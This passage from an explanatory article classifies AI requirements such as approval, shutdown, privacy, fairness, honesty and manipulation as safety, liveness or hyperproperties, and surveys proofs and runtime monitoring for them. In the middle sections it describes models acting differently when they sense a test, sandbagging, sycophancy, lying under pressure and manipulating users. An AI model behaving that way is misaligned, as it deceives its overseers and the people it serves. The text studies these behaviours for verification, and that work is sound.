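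Taken literally, global robustness is nearly useless, because it forces a network to give every image the same label if images can vary continuously. A chain of small steps then leads from any image to any other, and the network may not change its answer at any step. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by comparing two inputs only if the network is highly confident about at least one of them. The network may then change its answer where its confidence is low. The new requirement is still 2-safety, because each run includes the network's confidence as well as its answer.

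Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats it as global robustness for decisions about people, so it is 2-safety if each decision counts as a separate run. The paper also defines a version for one long sequence of decisions by the same classifier. A sequence violates this version if two similar people in it received dissimilar decisions, and no later decision can undo the violation. Individual fairness is therefore an ordinary safety property if the whole sequence counts as a single run.

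A fair sequence of decisions does not prove that the classifier is fair, since the people it would treat unequally may never have applied. Requiring every possible sequence to be fair is equivalent to the 2-safety version if the classifier has no memory and people can apply in any order, because every unequally treated pair then appears in some sequence. The equivalence fails for an agent with memory. Such an agent could be consistent within every sequence by copying its first decision whenever a similar person applies, but still accept the first applicant in one run and reject a nearly identical first applicant in another.

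### Acting the same in tests

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave the same way afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that a model's awareness of being evaluated might change its behaviour and distort the measurements. One remedy is to require the model to act the same whether or not the situation looks like a test. A violation consists of two runs with the same task but different signs of a test and different actions, such as caution in a test and carelessness in ordinary use. Neither run violates the requirement on its own, so the requirement is 2-safety.

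Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, describes the problem as one of information flow. The concern is that a hidden variable, with the value "evaluation" or "deployment", influences the system's behavior. The requirement is then noninterference, with the hidden variable as the protected input. It has the same form as a secrecy requirement, although here it doesn't matter if an observer learns that a test is under way.

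The specification writer has to decide which differences between testing and deployment count as signs of a test and which belong to the task. Santos-Grueiro mentions prompt structure, formatting and access to tools among the differences that can reveal a test. Formatting should not affect an agent's actions, but access to tools must, since an agent without an email tool can't send the emails it would send in deployment. A tester who compares two staged situations learns only whether the model reacts to the signs that differ between them.

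*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to make the testing side of the comparison more realistic by imitating real use. On three measures of how often GPT-5.2 recognised or discussed an evaluation, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use. These rates are evidence about awareness, whereas the requirement concerns behaviour, so a model that notices every test but behaves as usual still meets it.

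Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts several other requirements in the same class because each compares two runs that differ in one input. A sycophantic model changes its verdict on a claim when the user expresses the opposite opinion. A decision is counterfactually unfair if it would change with a sensitive attribute such as the applicant's race. Xu also includes sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms, but calls this application an analogy. The paper's experiments cover only sycophancy and leakage between users. The caution about sandbagging is sensible, since a difference between two scores doesn't show that the model lowered its performance on purpose.

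Models that sample their words often give different answers to the same input, so the requirement has to compare the probabilities of answers instead of single answers. Xu shows that equality of probabilities is not a k-safety property for any k.

### The purpose rule

The scheduling assistant's privacy requirement is a special case of a rule that Pandey and colleagues propose for agents in general. What an agent discloses may depend on public inputs and on the part of the sensitive context that its purpose authorises it to use, but on nothing else. For a system T, the rule is:

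*For all runs t and t′ of T, if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).*

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and the other public inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent may read, and obs(t) is what it discloses. The function D extracts the authorised view of the context, and α keeps the aspects of the disclosure that matter to the policy. In words, if two runs have the same public inputs and the same authorised view, the agent's disclosures must match in those aspects.

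Pandey and colleagues also use a scheduling assistant as their example. The user has agreed to share only free and busy times, so D keeps whether each slot is free and drops the reasons for busy slots. The function α keeps the slots the assistant offers, any reason it gives, the level of detail and the recipient. In the violation they describe, which resembles the dentist and job-interview runs, the assistant offers slot 10 if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview.

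The rule is always 2-safety, but every single-run safety property is 2-safety as well. Pandey and colleagues give an exact condition for when the rule is truly relational, meaning that no set of good runs can express it:

*There are finite runs a and b with low(a) = low(b), D(hi(a)) = D(hi(b)) and α(obs(a)) ≠ α(obs(b)).*

The proof that the condition is sufficient uses systems with only one run. Such a system always satisfies the rule, because its run is compared only with itself. If a set of good runs P could express the rule, P would therefore contain both a and b. The system with exactly these two runs would then satisfy the rule too, but a and b differ in just the way the rule forbids, so no such P exists. Their theorem that a monitor limited to single runs can't detect violations without raising false alarms also relies on this argument.

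The condition is also necessary. Without such a pair, no system can violate the rule, so the set of all runs expresses it. No such pair exists, for example, if α discards everything about the disclosure.

The condition is easy to satisfy because a and b can be any conceivable runs. Even if D authorises the agent to use the entire context, the rule still requires the same inputs to produce the same disclosure every time, so two runs can break it. A more informative version applies to a whole policy that combines the purpose rule with single-run rules. The policy is relational if a and b can be chosen from the runs that the single-run rules permit.

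Suppose the scheduling assistant must also follow the rule "offer the two earliest free slots to whoever asked, and add nothing else". Any two permitted runs with the same request and the same free slots now contain the same offer, so the purpose rule adds nothing and the whole policy is a single-run requirement. One run in which the assistant offers a later slot is enough to show a violation. However, the assistant can no longer use its judgement about which slots suit the meeting. Pandey and colleagues argue that useful assistants keep some freedom over what they disclose, and this freedom makes the purpose rule relational.

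### Explanations

Explainability requires a flow of information, unlike noninterference, which forbids one. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, describe explainability as an intended flow of information about what would have happened under other circumstances. They ask whether a system makes explanations available when people need them, and leave aside what makes a particular explanation good.

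In the example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses a preferred field (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same moment, an applicant chooses the field and gender to apply with, and gets an offer if both match. The applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards in the explainable system, but never in the unexplainable one. The two systems produce the same runs and differ only in what the applicant can observe.

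The requirement is that an applicant who gets no offer always knows some attributes with which they would have got one. This refers to other runs in two ways. The applicant knows something if it holds in every run that has looked the same to the applicant so far. Whether other attributes would have led to an offer depends on the runs that contain those attributes and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual run.

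Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. She would have got the offer if she had applied for sales, and she knows this if she can see the recruiter's preference. If she can't see it, she can't rule out a run in which the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting and applying for sales would have failed too. The same problem arises for any other attributes she considers, so the system with the hidden preference violates the requirement.

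Explainability in this sense is not hypersafety, because an explainable system can stop being explainable when some of its runs are removed. If only the run in which this applicant is unsuccessful remained, there would be no run in which another application succeeds, so she could not know of one.

Finkbeiner and Siber also define looser versions. In one, the applicant must know that some attributes would have led to an offer, but need not know which. Another allows explanations in terms of the recruiter's choices, which matters if the applicant cannot qualify for accounting and the recruiter wants an accountant. For systems with finitely many states, a program can decide whether a given requirement written in Finkbeiner and Siber's logic holds.

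### Honesty and manipulation

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which requires a system's statements to describe the world correctly. If runs include the relevant facts about the world, truthfulness is a safety property, since a single false statement completes a bad prefix. Honesty depends on what the system believes, so it can't be classified until someone defines what it means for the system to believe something.

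The recorded state could include the system's beliefs, for example if researchers learn to read them reliably from a network's internal activity. "The system never asserts what it believes to be false" would then be a safety property, whose bad prefixes end with an assertion that contradicts the belief recorded at that moment.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer beliefs from other runs instead. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes in order to be believed. They elicit the statement by putting the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They infer the belief by asking about the same fact three times in a neutral way, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they conclude that the model has no belief and do not count a lie. It can therefore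 take six runs to show that the model lied, and no single run is a violation on its own. For a deterministic model, honesty in this sense is 6-safety.

The two formalizations can give different verdicts on the same model. If pressure actually changes a model's belief, its statement matches its recorded belief at that moment but contradicts its neutral answers. Ren and colleagues try to avoid such cases by leaving out prompts that present new evidence.

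*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) also defines belief through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though the proposition were true and its behaviour responds to whether the proposition is true. Checking for that response requires considering what the agent would have done if the proposition's truth had been different, so this definition compares runs too.

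Manipulation raises the same difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both the process and the outcome of manipulation in experiments with 10,101 people. They measured the process by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages. "The model uses no manipulative cues" is a safety property if there is a list of cues and a reliable way to recognise them.

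Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model, while a control group read information cards instead. The requirement "On average, talking to the model changes beliefs no more than reading the cards does" concerns an average over runs, so it is hyperliveness. A requirement that no conversation move anyone's belief by more than 20 points would be a safety property if the ratings are recorded, but it would also forbid honest persuasion beyond that limit.

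These versions are not interchangeable. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so proving that a model uses no such cues does not show that it has little influence on people. The EU's AI Act takes outcomes into account, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

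### The requirements by class

For systems that make no random choices, the requirements fall into these classes:

| Requirement | Class | What shows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call without approval | Safety | A prefix that ends with an unapproved call |
| Staying within scope and budget | Safety | A prefix that ends with an action outside the task or over the limit |
| Halting within n steps of a stop command | Safety | A prefix in which the system is still running n steps after the command |
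| Answering every request | Liveness | One infinite run in which a request never gets an answer |
| Eventually obeying a stop command | Liveness | One infinite run in which the system never obeys |
| Robustness around one input with a stated correct output | Safety | One nearby input with a different output |
| Global robustness | 2-safety | Two similar inputs with different outputs |
| Individual fairness, one decision per run | 2-safety | Two similar people with dissimilar decisions |
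| Individual fairness, all decisions in one run | Safety | A prefix that contains two such decisions |
| Acting the same in tests | 2-safety | Two runs with the same task but different actions |
| The purpose rule | 2-safety | Two runs with the same public inputs and authorised view but different disclosures |
| Operators could still shut the system down from any point | Hyperliveness | The full set of runs |
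| Averages over all runs | Hyperliveness | The full set of runs |
| Explainability, as in the hiring example | Hyperproperty, but not hypersafety | A failed application, compared with the system's other runs |
| Honesty, with beliefs in the recorded state | Safety | A prefix that ends with an assertion the system believes to be false |
| Honesty, with beliefs inferred as in MASK | 6-safety | One statement under pressure and up to five neutral answers |
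| No manipulative cues | Safety | A prefix that ends with a cue |
| No more influence on average than information cards | Hyperliveness | The full set of runs |

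## Proving a requirement of each class

Infinitely many endless runs cannot be checked one by one, so a proof has to be built from the individual steps that make them up. Proofs of safety and liveness use the steps of one copy of the system, while proofs of k-safety use k copies. If a requirement is that certain runs must exist, the proof also needs a method for constructing them.

### Safety: a condition no step can break

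Take one invitation in the scheduling assistant, and suppose the code keeps three yes-or-no variables about it: *approved*, *queued* and *sent*. All three start as "no", and only three steps can change them:

- The user approves the invitation, and *approved* becomes "yes".
- The assistant puts the invitation in the outbox, and *queued* becomes "yes". The code allows this only if *approved* is already "yes".
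- The mail program sends what is in the outbox, and *sent* becomes "yes". The mail program knows nothing about approvals.

The approval requirement holds if every state the system reaches satisfies this condition:

*If sent is "yes", then approved is "yes".*

The natural way to prove it is by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A condition that passes both tests is an inductive invariant, and this one fails the second. Suppose *queued* is "yes" and the other two variables are "no". The condition holds, since nobody has sent anything, but the mail program's next step breaks it. The system never gets into that state, so the condition is true of every run, but the induction fails because the condition does not rule the state out.

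The remedy is to prove something stronger:

*If queued or sent is "yes", then approved is "yes".*

The stronger condition holds at the start. The user's step only makes *approved* "yes", which can't break it. The assistant's step happens only when *approved* is "yes". The mail program's step happens only when *queued* is "yes", and the condition implies that *approved* is also "yes" in that case. The condition is therefore an inductive invariant, and the approval requirement follows from it.

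Of the eight combinations of values, the original condition allows six, the stronger one allows five, and the system reaches four. An invariant may include states that the system never reaches, as long as no step leads out of it. The set of reachable states is always an inductive invariant, so a suitable one exists whenever the requirement holds. It is hard to find one that people or programs can write down and check.

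The assistant's language model decides when to queue an invitation, but the proof does not include it. The proof assumes the assistant can attempt any step at any time, so it holds even if the model misreads a message or follows instructions hidden in a malicious email. This works only because ordinary code sets and checks *approved*. If the language model could set the variable, the proof would have to include the model.

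### The undecidability objection

Critics of formal guarantees point out that verification is impossible in general, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the relevant results. Non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure always answers them correctly. Verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. Großmann also cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that non-trivial alignment properties are undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation.

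The approval requirement shows where the undecidability comes from. Any program that sends nothing can be given a last line that sends an unapproved invitation. The new program violates the requirement exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

However, a developer does not need a checker that works for every program. She can choose a design with a simple proof and reject one whose proof she cannot find. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Some large systems also have proofs. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that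 seL4 enforces integrity and a form of noninterference.

This reply is much stronger for some requirements than for others. It works for the approval requirement because a single check in ordinary code determines whether an invitation can go out. Nobody has a comparable check for "the assistant never asserts what it believes to be false", because violations of that requirement happen inside the language model's computation.

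### Liveness: a quantity that cannot fall forever

The reply requirement says that the assistant eventually answers every request. Suppose it handles requests in order of arrival and takes three steps over each one: it reads the calendar, chooses slots and sends the answer. Pick any request in the queue. Let p be the number of unanswered requests ahead of it, and let s be the number of steps left on the request at the front. A ranking function for the chosen request is:

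*r = 3p + s*

With two requests ahead and no work done on the first, r is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. Every step the assistant completes lowers r by one. If the step does not finish the front request, s falls by one. If it does, p falls by one and s goes from 1 back to 3, so r goes from 3p + 1 to 3(p − 1) + 3 = 3p. New requests join the back of the queue, so they leave r unchanged. Since r is a whole number that never drops below zero, it cannot fall forever. It reaches zero when the assistant answers the chosen request.

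The proof fails if messages from the user's boss can jump the queue, because each of them raises r by 3. The requirement itself could then fail too, because a boss who writes often enough could keep a colleague waiting forever.

A second gap remains even without the boss. The argument shows that r falls whenever the assistant completes a step, but not that the assistant keeps completing steps. If the calendar service never responds, r can stay at 9 forever. The proof therefore needs fairness assumptions, which say that certain steps eventually happen:

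- *Weak fairness:* if a step stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens. This is enough for a calendar service that is slow but always available.
- *Strong fairness:* if a step becomes possible again and again, it eventually happens. A calendar service that keeps crashing and recovering needs this stronger assumption, because otherwise the assistant might only ever try to read the calendar during an outage.

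The proof may also need an assumption about the user. Suppose the assistant sometimes asks whether it may move a tentative appointment and waits for a reply. The proof then works only if the user eventually answers every such question, which is a lot to assume about a busy person. A better design waits a day for a reply and, if none comes, offers only slots that are already free, so the proof relies on a clock rather than on the user.

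For an agent that uses many tools, these assumptions can be the weakest part of a liveness proof. If a supplier permanently switches off one tool, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the agent.

### k-safety: several copies side by side

The privacy requirement needs two runs to violate, so an invariant for one copy of the assistant cannot prove it. Gilles Barthe and colleagues introduced self-composition, which turns a comparison of two runs into a question about a single run of a larger system. Clarkson and Schneider generalised the idea from two runs to k. Write Sᵏ for the system that runs k copies of S side by side, so that each of its states is a list of k states of S. Their theorem is:

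*For every system S and every k-safety requirement K, there is a safety property K′ such that S meets K exactly if Sᵏ meets K′.*

To see why, suppose S violates K. By the definition of k-safety, at most k finite prefixes of S's runs are enough to show this. The k copies can produce those prefixes together, with spare copies repeating one of them, until the longest is complete. This gives a finite prefix of a combined run, and K′ forbids every combined run that begins with such a prefix. Conversely, if a combined run violates K′, its k components are runs that S can produce, so S violates K.

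For the scheduling assistant, suppose the code first copies the free and busy times into a variable called *view*, leaving out the reasons. The language model then receives *view* and the colleague's message, and computes *offer*. Assume for now that it makes no random choices. Run two copies, marked 1 and 2, that start with the same free and busy times and the same message, but possibly with different reasons. The aim is to prove:

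*offer₁ = offer₂*

This condition is not inductive. In a state where the views differ and neither copy has made an offer yet, the condition holds, but the next step may break it. As with the outbox, the remedy is to add what is missing:

*slots₁ = slots₂, message₁ = message₂, view₁ = view₂ and offer₁ = offer₂*

Copying equal free and busy times produces equal views. A deterministic model that receives equal views and equal messages produces equal offers. Every step therefore preserves the combined condition, whatever the language model computes, and the proof still holds if the developer replaces the model with another deterministic one.

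Now suppose she adds the reasons to *view*, hoping the assistant will learn which appointments it can suggest moving. Copy 1 may then hold a dentist's appointment and copy 2 a job interview, so the proof fails at the first step. The assistant may still leak nothing, since the language model might ignore the reasons, but proving that would require analysing the model. Memory causes the same problem. If the assistant remembers an email about the interview, the invariant must also require the two memories to be equal, and they are not.

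Security researchers often carry out such proofs one step at a time. Barthe describes a technique by Goguen and Meseguer called unwinding, which starts from a relation between states that an attacker cannot tell apart. One lemma shows that related states lead to related states. Another shows that certain steps, taken by one copy alone, leave the state looking the same to the attacker. Together the lemmas prove noninterference without the need to examine whole runs. The relation serves as the inductive invariant on two copies.

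Self-composition also lets people check hyperproperties with tools that can only check single runs. TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, cannot express hyperproperties. *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* works around this with a new specification that contains two copies of an existing one. In the existing specification, two threads each read a counter, add one and write the result back. The new specification requires both copies to end with the same number. The TLA+ checker finds a combined run in which one copy ends with 2 and the other ends with 1 because both its threads read the counter before either wrote to it.

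The main drawback is size. If one copy has n states, k copies have up to nᵏ, so two copies of a system with a million states can have a trillion. How the copies take turns also matters. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that two recursive programs running in parallel need two stacks, so the combination is generally not a recursive program, and tools for recursive programs do not apply to it directly. Running one program after the other avoids this, but the invariant may then have to describe everything the first program computed.

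### Two copies of a neural network

Global robustness requires a network to treat similar inputs alike. It is a 2-safety property, and researchers prove it using two copies of the network. Unlike in the scheduling assistant, no ordinary code guarantees the property, so they have to analyse the network itself.

Most of these networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The usual tools compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. When there are two copies of the network, computing their ranges separately loses information about how the copies relate. Suppose a unit's input lies between 0 and 1 in both copies, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. The separate ranges show only that the outputs differ by at most 1. If the tool also tracks the difference, it can lower that bound to 0.1, because a ReLU never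 increases the gap between two inputs.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, a tool built on this idea. TwoSafe proved the requirement for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while the best previous method had handled up to 15. The table gives TwoSafe's times for pairs of inputs that differ by at most 0.001 in each coordinate, where the network's confidence in at least one of its two answers exceeds a threshold. Each attempt had a limit of two hours.

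| Task of the network | ReLUs | Inputs | Confidence above 0.6 | Confidence above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying particles at CERN | 80 | 16 | No result | 2.35 seconds |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 | 5 | No result | 182 seconds |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 500 | 561 | 1.40 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

The largest network was the easiest to verify at the lower threshold. One likely reason is that its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which other work had found to make networks easier to verify. But when the permitted difference rose to 0.01, TwoSafe ran out of memory on this network at a threshold of 0.6 and reached a proof only at 0.99.

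Athavale and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement, which compares two answers only if the network is confident about both. With a difference of 0.01, TwoSafe proved this requirement for the activity network at a confidence threshold of 0.9 and found a real counterexample at 0.6. The weaker requirement makes sense when a person reviews the uncertain cases, but it allows a tiny change to turn a confident answer into a different, low-confidence one.

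In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verified larger networks over smaller regions. They started with RaVeN, an existing tool that computes approximate bounds on the differences between two copies of a network. These bounds can be so wide that they cause false alarms, which are apparent violations that the network cannot produce. When RaVeN failed, their tool, SABRE, picked a neuron and split the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron's input is higher in the first copy or the second. Each case has tighter bounds, and SABRE can split it again if necessary.

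The test set contained 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN solved 115 of them and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 unsolved. For the largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, the two tools solved 50 of 156. The problems for image networks covered only pairs of images close to one chosen image, with no pixel differing from it by more than 12/256 of the brightness range, so "global" robustness in these tests meant consistency among near-copies of one image. Splitting on differences was not always better, since methods that split on a neuron in a single copy solved more problems than SABRE on one of the five benchmarks.

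Verification with one copy works on much larger networks, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. Neither approach can verify the language models in today's agents. Developers can choose a kind of network that is easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) studies networks built from logic gates, which suit SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true). The paper uses a SAT solver to verify global robustness and fairness.

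### When the proof must supply a run

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced HyperLTL in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* so that people could state requirements on several runs in one formula. It gives names to runs, such as π₁ and π₂, and lets a formula refer to both. The privacy requirement becomes:

*∀π₁. ∀π₂. (in(π₁) = in(π₂)) → □(offer(π₁) = offer(π₂))*

Here ∀ means "for every run", *in* stands for the initial free and busy times and the message, and □ means "at every step". If every quantifier in a formula is ∀, a tool can check the formula's temporal part on the self-composition, much as it checks a requirement on one run.

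Requirements that also contain ∃, "there is a run", are harder. The coin-tossing assistant, which offers either 9 o'clock alone or both 9 and 11, violates the formula above, but it may meet this one:

*For every run, there is a run in which the busy slot is a dentist's appointment and the colleague sees the same events.*

If this holds, a colleague can never rule out the dentist. A complete method has to identify every run that has a suitable partner and then show that the system has no other runs. To do that, it has to describe the runs without a partner, and this description can be exponentially larger than the original. For example, 20 states can become 2²⁰, which is over a million. Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential, so two switches can turn 20 states into something like 2 to the power of 2²⁰.

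*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a method that takes less computation and treats the check as a game. A player called the refuter builds the first run one step at a time. After each step, the verifier adds a step to the second run. If the verifier has a strategy that always produces a suitable second run, the requirement holds. In the coin example, the verifier starts with a dentist's appointment and copies the refuter's coin toss. If the refuter's run has a job interview and the coin lands heads, the verifier's coin also lands heads, and both runs contain the same offer. Other people can check the strategy without repeating the search.

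The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the verifier may have to commit too early. For example, the assistant might toss its coin before acknowledging a request if the busy slot is a dentist's appointment, but afterwards if it is an interview. The colleague sees the same acknowledgements and the same possible offers in both cases, so the requirement still holds. But the verifier must toss first, and the refuter can then choose the other result. A prophecy variable solves this by making the refuter announce its toss in advance. This is legitimate because the requirement lets the second run depend on the whole of the first.

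For some other orders of quantifiers, the verifier would see too much of the other runs. "There is a run π₁ such that every run π₂ …" requires one fixed π₁ that works for every π₂, but a verifier who watched π₂ while building π₁ could win the game even though no such π₁ exists. Beutner and Finkbeiner prevent this by giving each run its own player, who sees only the runs that come earlier in the formula. Their game remains decidable and covers every order of quantifiers, but a requirement can hold even when no winning strategy exists to prove it.

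Timing causes another difficulty, since HyperLTL compares runs in lock-step. Suppose the assistant writes an extra log entry before answering whenever the busy slot is marked private. The offers are the same, but one arrives a step later, so the formula is violated. This result is right only if colleagues can measure the delay. Asynchronous HyperLTL lets a proof pause one run while the other catches up. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, developed a game for this logic too. Their method cannot be complete, because checking such requirements is undecidable even for finite-state systems.

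Tools for HyperLTL mostly require low-level descriptions of systems. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) extends Alloy, a popular language for software designs, to check hyperproperties. In its example, a conference editor decides which articles to accept, and a reviewer should learn nothing about articles assigned only to other people. An editor who always adopts the most favourable review of an article satisfies noninterference. An editor who picks any one of the article's reviews violates it, because the same reviews can lead to different decisions. This editor still satisfies generalized noninterference, which permits harmless randomness. If the editor can also pick from reviews of other articles, the tool finds a violation of generalized noninterference too. These checks covered up to three reviewers and three articles, so a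 positive result guarantees nothing about a real conference.

Before attempting a proof, it helps to check that the requirements do not contradict each other. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) presents FOLHyper, a tool that looks for such contradictions in HyperLTL and can also show that one requirement implies another. The general problem is undecidable when "there is a run" follows "for every run" in a requirement, so the tool sometimes gives no answer.

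When automatic tools fail, people can use proof assistants instead. Dardinier and Müller developed Hyper Hoare Logic, a set of rules for proving and disproving hyperproperties of programs. They used a proof assistant to show that the rules are sound and complete, but people still have to guide individual proofs. Barthe notes that few projects of this kind deal with hyperproperties in general, despite their importance in security.

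### The refinement problem

Engineers often prove a requirement about a design that may permit several behaviours, then fill in the details to produce a program that uses some of them. This process, called refinement, only removes runs, so it preserves every single-run requirement but not every hyperproperty. For example, refinement caused the system that could output 0, 1 or a secret bit to reveal the secret.

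The coin-tossing assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose the design says only that the assistant may offer 9 o'clock alone or both 9 and 11, and someone proves that either offer is possible whatever the reason a slot is busy. A programmer then implements the choice with the rule "offer both, unless the busy slot is a job interview". The design allows every run of this program, so a test that examines runs one by one finds nothing wrong. But a colleague who is offered only 9 o'clock can now infer that the busy slot is a job interview.

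The problem arises because "may" has two meanings. In the proof, it meant that the finished system would keep both options open, but the programmer read it as permission to choose between them. One remedy is to repeat the proof on the finished program. Another is to prove a hypersafety requirement, such as the deterministic form of the privacy requirement, because a system that meets a hypersafety requirement still meets it after any of its runs are removed.

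Even hypersafety can fail when a program gains behaviour that the design did not describe. Barthe discusses this in compilers, which translate programs into machine code. The standard definition of a correct compiler does not guarantee that security properties survive translation, and researchers have documented cases in which they did not. For example, a program's running time may depend on a secret. If the runs in the original proof contain only inputs and outputs, the proof does not cover an attacker who measures running time.

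### The world-model objection

A proof about the scheduling assistant shows that the mail program never sends an invitation unless *approved* is "yes". The proof covers the world model, in which only a genuine approval changes the variable. In reality, a child playing with the phone may have pressed the button, or the user may have pressed it by mistake, so the proof does not show that the user wanted the invitation.

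Critics of guaranteed-safe AI think this gap rules out the most ambitious uses. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of them on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. The critics argue that biology and human society are even harder to model, that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and that any guarantees will be about rough approximations over short periods.

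The defenders accept that every guarantee concerns a model, but say the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the world can do and perhaps more. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. An overapproximation also doesn't need complete data on the starting conditions. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch control to a simpler, more cautious system. The defenders add that short-lived guarantees are still useful if the system must pass a new check before it continues, and that other approaches to AI safety also rest on assumptions about the world, often unstated.

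How far this reply works depends on the class of the requirement. If the model contains every run that can really happen, the real system is a refinement of the model, so single-run requirements and hypersafety requirements proved about the model also hold for the real system. Proofs that certain runs exist do not carry over, because the model may also contain runs that cannot really happen. For example, it may include a run in which operators shut the system down, while the real switch is broken. Proving that a shutdown remains possible therefore requires evidence that the real system can produce such a run.

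Overapproximation can also make a k-safety proof fail needlessly. Suppose the calendar service sometimes omits a free slot for reasons unrelated to the user's appointments, and the model does not specify when. One copy of the assistant may then receive a slot that the other does not, so their offers differ and the privacy proof fails. Treating the omission as an input that must be the same in both copies can repair the proof, but this adds an assumption about the calendar service that must be justified.

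The defenders' argument does not answer the critics' main point, because no proof can show that a model includes everything that can happen in the world. Statistical tests can support but not prove the claim that it does. That claim is much easier to defend for an outbox with three variables than for the spread of an engineered virus, the kind of danger that led people to propose guaranteed-safe AI.

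## Monitoring a running system

A proof covers every run of a world model, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A monitor observes the real system and needs no such model, but it observes only the runs that happen, and only the part of each run that has happened so far. It can therefore report only what these finite prefixes are enough to determine.

### Broken, met or not yet known

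After each event, a monitor can give one of three verdicts:

- *Broken:* no continuation of the run meets the requirement, so the prefix is a bad prefix.
- *Met:* every continuation meets the requirement, so the prefix is a good prefix.
- *Not yet known:* some continuations meet the requirement and others break it.

The first two verdicts are final. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) develops a theory of such verdicts and checks all its proofs with a proof assistant. Three simple requirements show how the verdicts work. Let p be the event "the assistant sends an invitation".

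A monitor can detect a violation of "never p", but it can never confirm that the system satisfies it. If p is sending an invitation, the first invitation violates the specification permanently. Until then, the verdict is "not yet known", even after a year without an invitation.

"Eventually p" works the other way round. The first invitation meets it, and no prefix can break it.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on "p infinitely often", where p means that the assistant sends an invitation. Whatever has happened so far, the assistant might still break the requirement by sending nothing more, or meet it by sending an invitation every day forever.

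A monitor can never report that a liveness property is broken, but it can confirm some of them. It can confirm "eventually p", which is usually called a guarantee property, meaning that every run that meets it has a good prefix. It cannot confirm "p infinitely often", which is also a liveness property, so knowing that a requirement is a liveness property does not tell an engineer whether it is worth monitoring.

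A monitor can never reach a verdict on the requirement that the scheduling assistant eventually reply to every request. After any finite prefix of a run, a colleague might send a request that the assistant ignores forever, which would violate the requirement, or the assistant might answer everything and receive no more requests, which would satisfy it. The monitor can confirm only that the assistant has answered particular requests, such as Monday's.

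### What counts as monitorable

A requirement is monitorable if watching a run can lead to a final verdict, but researchers disagree about how much this should promise. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions, including these:

- *Weak monitorability:* at least one prefix is good or bad.
- *BLS monitorability*, named after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart: every prefix has a continuation that leads to a good or bad prefix.
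- *Strong monitorability:* every run gets a final verdict after finitely many steps.

"p infinitely often" is not monitorable under any of these definitions. "Never p" and "eventually p" are BLS monitorable, like all safety and guarantee properties. They are not strongly monitorable, because if p never occurs, the monitor never reaches a verdict on either. "The assistant sends an invitation within the first ten events" is strongly monitorable, because the monitor reaches a verdict by the tenth event. Davidad's shutdown timer makes every single-run requirement strongly monitorable, provided that the specification covers only what happens before the timer runs out.

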